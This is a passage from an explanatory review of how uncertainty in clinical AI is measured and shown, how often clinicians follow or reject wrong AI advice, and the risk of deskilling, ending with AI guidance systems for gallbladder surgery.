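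But suppose a scan could separate the two halves. The surgeons would then operate only on the 50 patients at 45%, of whom 22.5 on average have the disease, and the gain would be 22.5 × 4 − 27.5 × 1, or 62.5 units. The scan would add up to 37.5 units, minus any harm it does. The main practical reason to show uncertainty is to help the surgeon see when to look for more information before deciding. Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), therefore has two thresholds, one for when to test and one for when to treat without testing.

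Riley and colleagues give an exception in which uncertainty alone reverses the choice. A man wants a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer is at least 5%. The model's equation gives him 5.1%, but averaging his risk over all the values the data allow gives 4.7%. This can happen only when the risk is very close to the threshold, where the choice matters least.

### A list of answers with a guaranteed error rate

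A system can return a list of possible diagnoses instead of a single diagnosis and a percentage. The lists are built so that at most, say, 10% of them leave out the right diagnosis. This method is called conformal prediction, and its common form has four steps.

1. The developers set aside some past cases that the model has never seen and whose correct diagnoses they know. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin lesions, used about 500.
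2. They give each case a score, such as one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model was far off.
3. They sort the 500 scores from low to high and take the 451st as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis that would score 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

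If the model gives a new patient 60% for one disease, 30% for another and 10% for a third, the list contains the first two. If she comes from the same population as the 500, her score is equally likely to take any of the 501 positions when ranked with theirs, so the correct diagnosis is on the list with a probability of 451/501, just over 90%. This guarantee holds even if the model's own percentages aren't calibrated, though a poor model produces longer lists.

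The 90% is an average across patients, so it may not apply to Ellen. If lists are right for 95% of ordinary patients, who make up nine tenths of the total, they can be right for as few as 45% of unusual patients and still meet the guarantee. The 90% may not apply to each kind of list either. When the question is whether a tumour is cancer, a list that says "cancer or benign" is always right but uninformative. If half the patients get that list, the single-answer lists need to be right only 80% of the time to bring the total to 90%. A surgeon who reads "cancer, guaranteed 90%" is then misled about that answer, even though the overall figure is correct.

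The average also covers the choice of past cases in the first step. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested the effect of this choice on images of colon tissue, with a target of 90%. When they used only 10 past cases, 19% of the resulting systems included the right answer less than 85% of the time. With 200 cases, the shortfall disappeared. The theory assumes a fresh set of cases each time, so unlucky draws average out, but a hospital would normally calibrate its system once and keep using that calibration. For a rare operation, collecting 200 past cases may take years.

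A patient from outside the population poses a worse problem, because the ranking argument no longer applies to her. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* reports that researchers generally expect these lists to be longer for ambiguous cases, and link this to noise in the data rather than to gaps in what the model has learned. A short list therefore does not prove that the model's data included patients like her.

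*Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, on lung cancer that has spread, takes a list containing both outcomes to mean that the measurements are not enough to tell whether the patient will respond to treatment, so the doctor should watch her more closely or order another test. That is sensible if a useful test remains. If not, the doctor needs a probability to compare with a threshold, and the list does not give one. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) says more generally that the theory does not define the best use of such a list.

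### Passing the case to a clinician

A simpler approach is deferral, in which the system gives an answer when its measured uncertainty is below a cut-off and otherwise hands the case to a clinician. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* sets out this rule formally. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Radiation Pneumonitis Risk Prediction* (2026) illustrates the benefit with a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy. When the researchers set aside the patients with the most uncertain predictions, the model's net benefit among the remaining patients increased.

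That result doesn't cover the patients they set aside, whom somebody still has to treat. At best, deferral can keep the error rate low among the cases the system keeps, and the system may still be confidently wrong about any one of those patients. The cut-off can also defer the wrong patients. In the radiotherapy study, uncertainty was highest for predictions near 50%. If the treatment threshold is 20%, a rule based only on the model's uncertainty would defer a patient at 50%, who is safely above the threshold, and keep a patient at 21%, whose treatment could change because of a small error.

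The clinician may find the deferred cases just as hard. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examining the gullet for early cancer tended to have been less confident in the cases where incorrect AI advice wrongly changed their minds, and the AI's assessments were often unstable in those cases too. Deferral should help most when the clinician has information that the model lacks, such as how frail a patient looks when she walks in. Withholding a prediction may also affect how the clinician decides. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), a randomised experiment, hiding some of the predictions limited the damage from inaccurate AI but changed how clinicians balanced false alarms against missed disease.

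### What clinicians do when they see the uncertainty

There is little evidence that displaying an AI's uncertainty improves clinicians' decisions. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) cites a systematic review that found the question largely unstudied, and the studies since then are small.

In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts saw images of blood cells with a model's classification and an uncertainty score. When the classification was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. Some of the wrong classifications had a low uncertainty score, which reassured the experts. Finding out whether the scores helped at all would require a comparison with experts who saw none. The researchers then added an explanation of where the uncertainty came from. In four instances, this made an expert more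 confident in a wrong answer because the explanation matched the expert's own doubts, even though shared doubts are not evidence that an answer is right.

The form of the warning may matter. In the Bayesian study, the "clinician" was an AI agent that combined findings from chest X-rays with other information. Raw uncertainty scores did not help it, but a yes-or-no flag for findings likely to be wrong cut its confident misdiagnoses on unreliable findings from 8.5% to 2.7%. Busy doctors might also do better with a flag than with a numerical score, but an experiment on software is not enough to establish that. A flag also needs a cut-off, which again raises the question of whose values set it.

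How certain clinicians feel is a poor measure of whether a display helps them. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, gave 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians a screen that charted a patient's risk over time and the factors behind it. The clinicians became more confident and found the work less taxing, but their accuracy stayed about the same. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee family doctors in Germany also said that language models made them feel less uncertain, mostly by confirming their own judgement, and one spoke of "a false sense of security".

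A randomised trial at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) tests a more promising design. According to the registry site Tundra Space, it was to enrol 100 participants and finish in December 2026. In one group, clinicians enter their own probability before they see anything from the AI, and the system then adjusts it, for example from 45% to 72%. In this example, the AI's evidence roughly triples the odds, from 45:55 to 72:28. The design keeps whatever the clinician noticed at the bedside, but it can count the same evidence twice if the clinician arrived at 45% partly because of a blood test that the model also uses.

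### Language models' stated confidence

Developers have two common ways to get a confidence figure from a language model. They can take it from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, or they can ask the model how sure it is. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) explains that outsiders can't access those probabilities in commercial models such as ChatGPT, and that earlier work had found the model's stated figure to be better calibrated.

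*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) had three models diagnose skin conditions from patients' own photographs and rate their confidence from one to five. The models' confidence averaged 3.0 to 3.2 across all their suggested diagnoses, compared with 2.65 for the dermatologists. More importantly, each model's confidence in its leading diagnosis hardly changed from case to case. The correlation between that confidence and the dermatologists', where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A clinic that referred patients to a doctor whenever the model reported low confidence would therefore not catch the cases dermatologists were unsure about.

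Cases that are hard for dermatologists may not be hard for a model, so the correlations alone do not prove that the confidence is worthless. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) is stronger evidence because it compares stated confidence with whether the answer was right. The researchers trained two models to state better calibrated confidence about medical images, but on questions that needed several steps of clinical reasoning, the stated confidence still could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Both models were small, and none of the three in the skin study was among the strongest available by late 2026, so newer systems may do better. However, the questions in *Just how sure are you?* were multiple-choice, and confidence is harder to calibrate when an answer can be partly right.

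A related failure is to give a diagnosis when the record doesn't support one. Sui, Rosen and colleagues (2026), in *The value of doubt*, describe a model called ConfiDx, which Zhou and colleagues trained to recognise cases with too little information for a definite diagnosis. A radiologist quoted in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* therefore overstates the problem in complaining that "the software will never say that it doesn't know."

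### Surgeons' own risk estimates

Surgeons seldom give an uncertainty interval either. Wong, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality*, followed 22,631 operations in 274 hospitals in the UK, Australia and New Zealand. Before each operation, the clinical team estimated the patient's risk of dying within 30 days. In 79% of cases, they used only their own judgement or a simple grade of the patient's general fitness.

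They ranked patients very well. Their AUC was 0.89, and the best of three calculators, the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT), reached 0.90, a difference that chance could explain. Calibration was worse, because the teams and the calculators all overestimated the risk of death. (Some of the teams' error may be to their credit, since a team that expects trouble may take steps to prevent it.)

Other studies have found similar results. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of surgeons' unaided predictions, with 33,657 patients. Surgeons overestimated deaths soon after surgery in five of the six studies that allowed the comparison. In the largest of these, on heart surgery, surgeons predicted 1.64 times as many deaths within 30 days as occurred, while the calculator predicted 1.30 times as many. This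 may be because surgeons remember the patients who died more vividly than the rest, or because they are thinking about deaths later in the year.

An abstract in *SCTS Annual Meeting 2022 Abstracts* (2023) pools four studies of heart surgery with 6,795 patients. Surgeons predicted that 6.90% would die and risk models predicted 6.94%, but only 4.74% did. If Ellen's calculator overestimated in the same proportion, her true risk would be about 6.8% rather than 10%, and the hospital would have turned her away by mistake under its 8% cut-off. A surgeon's opinion would not reliably have corrected this, because surgeons made the same error on average. For high-risk patients, however, surgeons underestimated the chance of dying.

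Surgeons' and calculators' estimates seem to reflect different information, and Wong and colleagues combined both in one formula, which raised the AUC to 0.92. Suppose SORT puts a patient's risk at 10%. Using the formula's published coefficients, the combined estimate is about 1% if the team had put the risk between 1% and 2.5%, and about 14% if the team had put it above 10% but no higher than 50%. If the team had said 5.1% to 10%, roughly agreeing with SORT, the combined estimate is only 5%, because the formula corrects for the tendency of both to overestimate risk. The team's judgement therefore contributes a lot to the estimate, but only after someone has checked such judgements against what happened to thousands of patients.

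Surgeons' predictions can also improve with feedback. In one study that Yang and colleagues describe, surgeons predicted complications, learned what had happened, and then judged a second group of patients. Their AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.90. Such feedback doesn't require AI, but few hospitals give it to surgeons routinely.

Simply showing surgeons the computer's figure seems to work less well than using a formula. In another study in the review, surgeons estimated the risk of death from written cases, with and without a prediction from an AI tool called POTTER. They ranked patients by risk more accurately after seeing the prediction, but still less accurately than POTTER alone. The written cases gave them no bedside knowledge to add, so when they departed from POTTER's figure, they were more likely to make it worse.

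## How often do clinicians follow AI advice that is wrong?

A hospital that gives a surgeon the final say relies on the surgeon to notice when the software is wrong. Researchers can test this by showing clinicians real or simulated AI advice and counting how often they follow it when it is wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice. Ellen's surgeon would make one if he turned her away because a faulty calculator showed a 30% risk. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it. He would make one if the scan software marked her narrow valve but not a bulge in her aorta, and he never looked for a bulge himself.

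Clinicians can also fail in the opposite direction, by rejecting advice that is right. Like patients, they may do this out of algorithm aversion.

### Nineteen surgeons and a mock AI

Morais, Filicori and colleagues tested surgeons on gallbladder removal (*Surgical Endoscopy*, 2026). According to *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in the surgical newsletter STITCHES, 19 surgeons looked at 20 still frames from robotic operations, with overlays suggesting where to cut. The overlays did not come from a working AI. The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the right ones.

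Suppose surgeons behaved the same way with a system that made 1,000 suggestions, 100 of them wrong.

| | Surgeon follows | Surgeon rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions | 692 | 208 | 900 |
| Wrong suggestions | 61 | 39 | 100 |

Of the 1,000 suggestions the surgeons review, 100 (10%) are wrong. Of the 753 they approve, 61 (8%) are wrong, so their approval adds very little assurance. Their rejections are also unreliable, since 208 of the 247 suggestions they reject, about five in six, are right.

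Following wrong advice can do more harm than rejecting correct advice. A surgeon who follows a wrong suggestion about where to cut can open the bile duct, whereas one who rejects a correct suggestion may lose only a minute exposing more tissue and finding a safe place to cut without the AI's help.

The experiment can't show how often either would happen in an operation. The surgeons were judging still frames, so they couldn't move the camera or pull tissue aside to see behind it, and their mistakes couldn't harm a patient. Because the system was a mock one, they also hadn't had months of using it to learn where it tends to fail. Their overall accuracy was 65.4%, which implies that roughly three in ten suggestions were wrong. Surgeons might be more suspicious of a system that is wrong this often than of one that is nearly always right. If so, they would catch fewer than 39 of every 100 errors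 made by the more accurate system. But a real system's errors might also be cruder and easier to spot.

A surgeon who accepts a wrong suggestion from an AI may not have been misled by it, because they might have chosen the same wrong spot without the overlay. To tell whether the advice changed a decision, researchers need to know what each clinician would have decided alone.

### Two hundred knees, read twice

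In a study by Wang and colleagues, 40 clinicians looked for a torn ligament in 200 knee cases, once with AI and once without. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. Leivaditis and colleagues use the study as a lesson for surgery.

Across 8,000 readings, clinicians' errors fell from about 1,020 without AI to 290 with it. In 132 of those 290, a clinician who had been right alone followed the AI's wrong answer. In 833 other readings, a clinician who had been wrong alone adopted the AI's correct answer, so the AI corrected clinicians about six times as often as it misled them.

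The clinicians were also fairly good at judging when to follow the AI. They switched to its answer about 97% of the time when they had been wrong alone and the AI was right, but only about 24% of the time when they had been right alone and the AI was wrong. The AI alone was right in about 91% of cases, so clinicians with AI did better than either did alone, as people hope when they put a clinician in charge. It probably helped that the clinicians could read the patient's history and examination findings, whereas the AI had only the scan.

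In the same study, the AI misled clinicians in 1.7% of all readings but in 24% of the readings where it could have misled them, so the rate depends heavily on which readings are counted. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports a rate of 7% among 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. That rate counts wrong advice overturning a correct judgement, so it isn't comparable with the 60.6% from the gallbladder frames and doesn't show that pathologists are more careful than surgeons.

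### Experience helps, but only partly

The best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine is a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, after seeing a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this study along with later work.

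Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time.

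Sánchez points out that the error rate, 12 in 40, was far higher than in systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The ratings are also partly a matter of judgement, and a radiologist who is unsure between two neighbouring categories loses little by choosing the one the AI suggests. The drop from 82% to 46% is good evidence that experts can be misled by wrong AI advice, but it gives little indication of how often this happens in routine practice.

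Later experiments also linked experience to less reliance on AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those further along in training had about 90% lower odds of automation bias, though the sample was too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. Aubreville also found that experienced pathologists depended less on the AI.

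In Wang's study, the AI misled clinicians without sports-medicine training more often than it misled sports-medicine experts, but it also corrected them far more often. Over 200 cases, it misled each clinician without that training 4.5 times on average and corrected them 36.1 times, compared with 1.6 and 4.4 times for each expert. These results don't justify limiting such systems to experts.

### Wrong advice from a language model

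A radiologist can check an AI's mark on a scan by looking at that spot again, but checking a language model's diagnosis and reasons may take as much thought as making the diagnosis from scratch. Sánchez suggests that this difference is why AI has helped clinicians more with images than with open-ended reasoning, though nobody has tested the explanation.

In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of AI advice in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could look at ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These physicians put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for those offered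 sound advice.

Those averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the physicians with planted errors were right about 62% of the time on the other three. The bad advice would then have lowered their scores by nearly 30 points on those cases, though they still resisted it more often than not. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how these physicians would have done with no advice.

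ChatGPT-4o is an old model, but its age matters less than usual here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and physicians who rarely see a mistake may check less carefully. An experiment with errors in half its cases can't measure that effect.

### What the software did not flag

Omission errors are harder to notice because there is no bad advice to point to afterwards. Taib and colleagues studied them by tracking the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers as they examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. According to Sánchez, when the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Readers seem to have treated an unmarked breast as cleared. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

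AI assistance might also make skilled surgeons more likely to miss an injury. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, surgeons watched videos of real operations and recorded any injury they noticed, some of them with an AI overlay. On one video, surgeons with a certificate of skill in keyhole surgery recognised the injury 70.4% of the time with the overlay and 84.6% without it. Uncertified surgeons did better with the overlay. The certified surgeons' result could be due to chance, and the paper only speculates that overlays distract experts. That possibility is still worth testing, because an overlay that draws the eye to one structure may draw it away from another.

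Some AI failures are impossible for a single clinician to detect. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. When Wong and colleagues checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen those alerts one patient at a time, so they could learn from a false alarm only that one patient didn't have sepsis, and they learned nothing when there was no alert.

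Physicians may keep following wrong AI advice even when they see the outcome of every decision. In two online experiments by Viñas, Blanco and Matute, described by Khusainov (2026) on the Russian site Medical Insider, 223 physicians imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI sorted each patient into a group that should respond well or a group that should not, and after each decision the physicians learned whether the patient had recovered. Many kept following the AI's classification when the recoveries contradicted it. In one experiment, participants failed to notice that the drug had no effect.

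### Right advice that clinicians reject

Clinicians also reject correct AI advice, as they did with 208 suggestions in the gallbladder example. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either their usual resources or those plus GPT-4. The median scores were 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians using it may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't measure why they scored lower than GPT-4 alone.

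Radiologists seem to give AI too little weight as well. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, whereas contextual information about the patient did. The radiologists moved too little towards the AI's prediction. They also treated that prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came partly from the same image. This makes them too sure when the AI agrees with them, because they count the same evidence twice.

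People discount advice from other people as well as from AI, so algorithm aversion may not explain all of this discounting. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. According to Sánchez, the advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This suggests that much of what researchers call automation bias is a general tendency to follow advice, so clinicians would also be prone to follow a wrong second opinion from a human.

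A surgeon can know that it is risky to ignore a good model out of habit and still not know which of its suggestions to reject. The surgeons who looked at the gallbladder frames followed some wrong suggestions and rejected some correct ones.

### Evidence from real patients

Most of these figures come from experiments in which the AI's advice was wrong far more often than a working system's would be. There is less evidence from clinical practice, and it is mixed.

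Computers were interpreting electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, long before current AI systems existed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease care, cites a study of recordings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, a much lower rate than in the mammography and gallbladder experiments. Unlike in those experiments, the wrong advice harmed patients, because in 10% of cases it led to heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners that they did not need.

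The MASAI trial in Sweden is the best evidence that AI support can be beneficial even if some automation bias occurs. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. If radiologists had been overlooking many cancers because the AI had not flagged them, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds. The rate was slightly lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76, although chance could explain that difference. Automation bias may well have occurred in the trial, but not often enough to cancel the benefit.

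Nothing like this exists for advice during surgery, so a hospital that buys a surgical advice system has to guess which of these two examples it will resemble.

### Remedies

Telling clinicians to be careful does not seem to help much. Wang's team warned their clinicians that the AI could be wrong, showed them examples of its mistakes, and displayed its confidence as a coloured bar. The AI still misled them most when its stated confidence was low. When the team later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, all denied that it had misled them, which suggests that people can agree with a warning without applying it to themselves.

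Making surgeons more suspicious of all suggestions would also lead them to reject right ones. Suppose that a stern warning made the surgeons in the table 20 percentage points less likely to accept any suggestion, right or wrong. They would follow 41 wrong suggestions instead of 61, but reject 388 right ones instead of 208. For each additional wrong suggestion they rejected, they would also reject nine more right ones. The warning might be justified if a wrong cut is more than nine times as bad as a needless rejection, but it would also remove much of the reason to have the software. A hospital really wants surgeons to get better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

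All 44 physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. The training may have helped somewhat, but its effect is unknown because every physician in the trial had taken the course.

The evidence conflicts on whether explanations help clinicians when an AI's advice is wrong. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which predictions from a deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. When the AI also displayed explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that chance could explain.

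In a 2026 study, Pesapane and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI ratings, after shifting 30% of those ratings by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the radiologists followed the altered ratings 36.1% of the time when the AI's rating appeared first, and 17.8% of the time when heatmaps showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI.

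Heatmaps may not halve the problem in practice, for two reasons. First, all six radiologists read the cases unaided first and with heatmaps last, so they had more practice with the images and the AI by the time they saw the heatmaps. Second, the researchers had altered the ratings by hand. If the heatmaps still came from the unaltered model, they may have visibly conflicted with the false ratings, whereas when an AI really makes a mistake, its heatmap would tend to support the mistake.

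**Deciding first.** Patients have more trust in doctors who reach a judgement before seeing the AI's, and many experts recommend this order. Pesapane's study suggests that it protects less than one would hope. When radiologists gave their own rating first and then saw a wrong one from the AI, they abandoned a correct first impression in 33.9% of cases, almost the same as the 36.1% when the AI's rating came first. Deciding first doesn't by itself make a doctor's final judgement independent of the AI, but if doctors record their first opinions, a hospital can check whether the changes they make afterwards tend to be improvements.

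**Withholding doubtful advice.** Wang and colleagues identified the range of outputs in which their AI was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them, and estimated what would have happened if it had given no advice in that range. This would have removed its advice on 16 of the 200 knees. Readings showing automation bias would have fallen by 41.7%, from 132 to 77, while the AI's corrections would have fallen by only 3.2%. Total errors would have fallen by only 8.6%. This estimate is optimistic because the team chose the range using the same readings on which they tested it, and no clinician actually worked under the rule.

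The most encouraging trial is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, coloured according to the average rating it received from three AI models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

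Unlike a warning, the traffic light marks particular cases, so it can reduce both kinds of mistake. But planted errors are probably the easiest for another model to catch, because no model made them on its own. If ChatGPT misdiagnoses a rare disease because the medical literature on it is poor, three other models trained on the same literature may show a green light. It is also unclear from the trial how much of the gain came from the light and how much from the benchmark figure.

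A hospital that adopts any of these will want to know whether it works. Sánchez suggests studying how often clinicians override the AI, but warns against using that rate alone as a measure of safety. The surgeons in the table reject a quarter of all suggestions, but that figure doesn't show whether the suggestions they reject are the wrong ones. A more informative test would include a few known errors in practice cases and count how many the surgeons catch.

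### When the skill itself fades

Deskilling, the German surgeons' main worry about AI, leads to the same problem more slowly. Surgeons who no longer work out for themselves where to cut will eventually be unable to tell when an overlay is wrong, however conscientious they are.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study in *Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths. They counted only procedures that 19 experienced doctors did without the software. In the three months before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, or six fewer in every hundred.

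The decline is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study compared two periods rather than randomly chosen groups, so anything else that changed between them could have caused it. Sánchez lists trends over time, the season, and differences between the patients. Differences between the patients seem especially plausible, because once AI was an option for some patients, those examined without it may have been a different mix. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences.

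Even if the software caused the decline, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully when it was off because they had got used to having help. We can't tell which happened from three months of data. A lapse of attention might disappear after a week of working without the software, while a lost skill would take retraining.

The loss also has to be set against what the software finds when it is on. In two randomised trials that Sánchez cites, it raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. Take the smaller gain, and suppose that doctors really do find adenomas in 6 percentage points fewer patients whenever they work without it. If a hospital uses the software in a share *s* of its procedures, it comes out ahead when

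9 × *s* > 6 × (1 − *s*)

which means when *s* is more than 40%. A centre that uses it for nearly everyone would find more adenomas overall, even with doctors who have become worse without it. One that uses it for one patient in five would find fewer. (Most of the extra adenomas in the larger-gain trial were small, so a count of them overstates the benefit somewhat.)

Many later articles discuss deskilling, but they add little direct evidence. Sánchez searched the literature up to August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured clinicians' unaided performance after they had used AI. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, cite a review that reports worse performance after clinicians lost AI support, but their example is again a decline in adenoma detection.

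There are no long-term data for surgery. Vaishya and Vaish write from the experience of orthopaedic surgeons and argue by analogy with aviation, where regulators expect pilots to keep practising manual flight. They worry most about trainees. An experienced surgeon can compare the AI's plan for a shattered joint with hundreds of cases they have planned themselves, but a trainee who has always seen the AI's plan first may become good at checking plans without learning to make one. This would not strictly be deskilling, because the trainee never had the skill, so a before-and-after study like the Polish one could not detect it.

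One proposal is the "AI-off" test, in which trainees regularly diagnose and plan without AI, then compare their plan with the AI's and explain where either might be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* proposes a similar criterion, whether a trainee's performance persists once the guidance is removed. Surgical programmes could do this at little risk with past cases or in simulation. The risk is higher with real patients, because a doctor who switches off the software during a colonoscopy to keep in practice is less likely to find an adenoma.

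Nobody has yet shown that such practice preserves the skill. Sánchez suggests a trial that would randomly assign whole training programmes to give residents AI early or not, then compare how well the residents reason without it. In surgery, such a trial would have to run for years, and the comparison programmes would have to keep AI away from their trainees throughout.

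## What changes under time pressure and in the operating room?

Before the operation, Ellen's surgeon can question the calculator's 10%, ask a colleague and decide the next day. Once he is operating, he may have only seconds to decide, and he can't undo some of his cuts. Blood, fat or scar tissue hides part of what he needs to see, and both his hands hold instruments, so he can't stop to read an explanation of the software's advice. He may depend on an assistant or a nurse to speak up if something looks wrong.

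Gallbladder removal has all of these features, and several groups have built AI guidance for it.

### Cutting the wrong duct

The gallbladder stores bile and drains through a short tube, the cystic duct, into the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. To take out the gallbladder, the surgeon closes and cuts the cystic duct. In the typical accident, the surgeon mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct and cuts it.

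Bile duct injury is rare. Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, put major injuries at about 0.15% to 0.36% of keyhole gallbladder removals, while estimates that include smaller leaks run from 0.4% to 1.5%. But surgeons in Japan alone did 118,825 of these operations in 2023, which would mean roughly 180 to 430 major injuries at the rates for major injury. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2022) cites evidence that a bile duct injury triples the risk of dying within a year.

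In a 2003 analysis of 252 bile duct injuries, Way and colleagues concluded that a visual illusion was the main cause in 97% of them. The surgeons made the movements they intended but had misread the anatomy. According to *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury Associated with Anomalies*, surgeons kept to their first interpretation even after noticing things that didn't fit it. For example, a surgeon who finds an unexpected second duct can take it for a harmless variation. All 252 operations ended in injury, so the analysis can't show how often surgeons have the same illusion but catch it in time.

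Keyhole surgery makes the illusion more likely. According to *Two Case Reports of Biliary Tract Injuries during Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, the surgeon sees a flat image, cannot feel the tissue, and sees less when there is heavy bleeding. Inflammation and scarring also distort the anatomical landmarks.

The standard defence is the "critical view of safety". Before cutting, the surgeon clears the tissue around the ducts, frees the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and confirms that exactly two structures enter it. In a study by Nijssen and colleagues, surgeons' notes recorded this view in 72% of operations, but the videos showed it in only 35.2%. Careless paperwork may explain some of that gap, but the rest seems to repeat Way's finding that surgeons saw what they expected to see.

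### How software marks safe and unsafe zones

Most of these injuries come from misreading the picture rather than from unsteady hands, so a system that offers a second reading, shown as colours on the screen, might help prevent them. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026) describe how they built one such system at a Tokyo university.

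1. An expert surgeon took 5 to 25 still frames from each of 73 recorded operations, skipping any that were blurred or misted.
2. Two surgeons outlined the gallbladder's surface and an "alert zone" near the main duct, where cutting needs special care. An expert then checked the outlines.
3. A program learned from these frames to label every pixel of a new picture.
4. The team compared its outlines with an expert's on 100 frames from ten other operations.
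5. The software then coloured the two regions on video. In live use, it would have to do this continuously on the surgeon's monitor.

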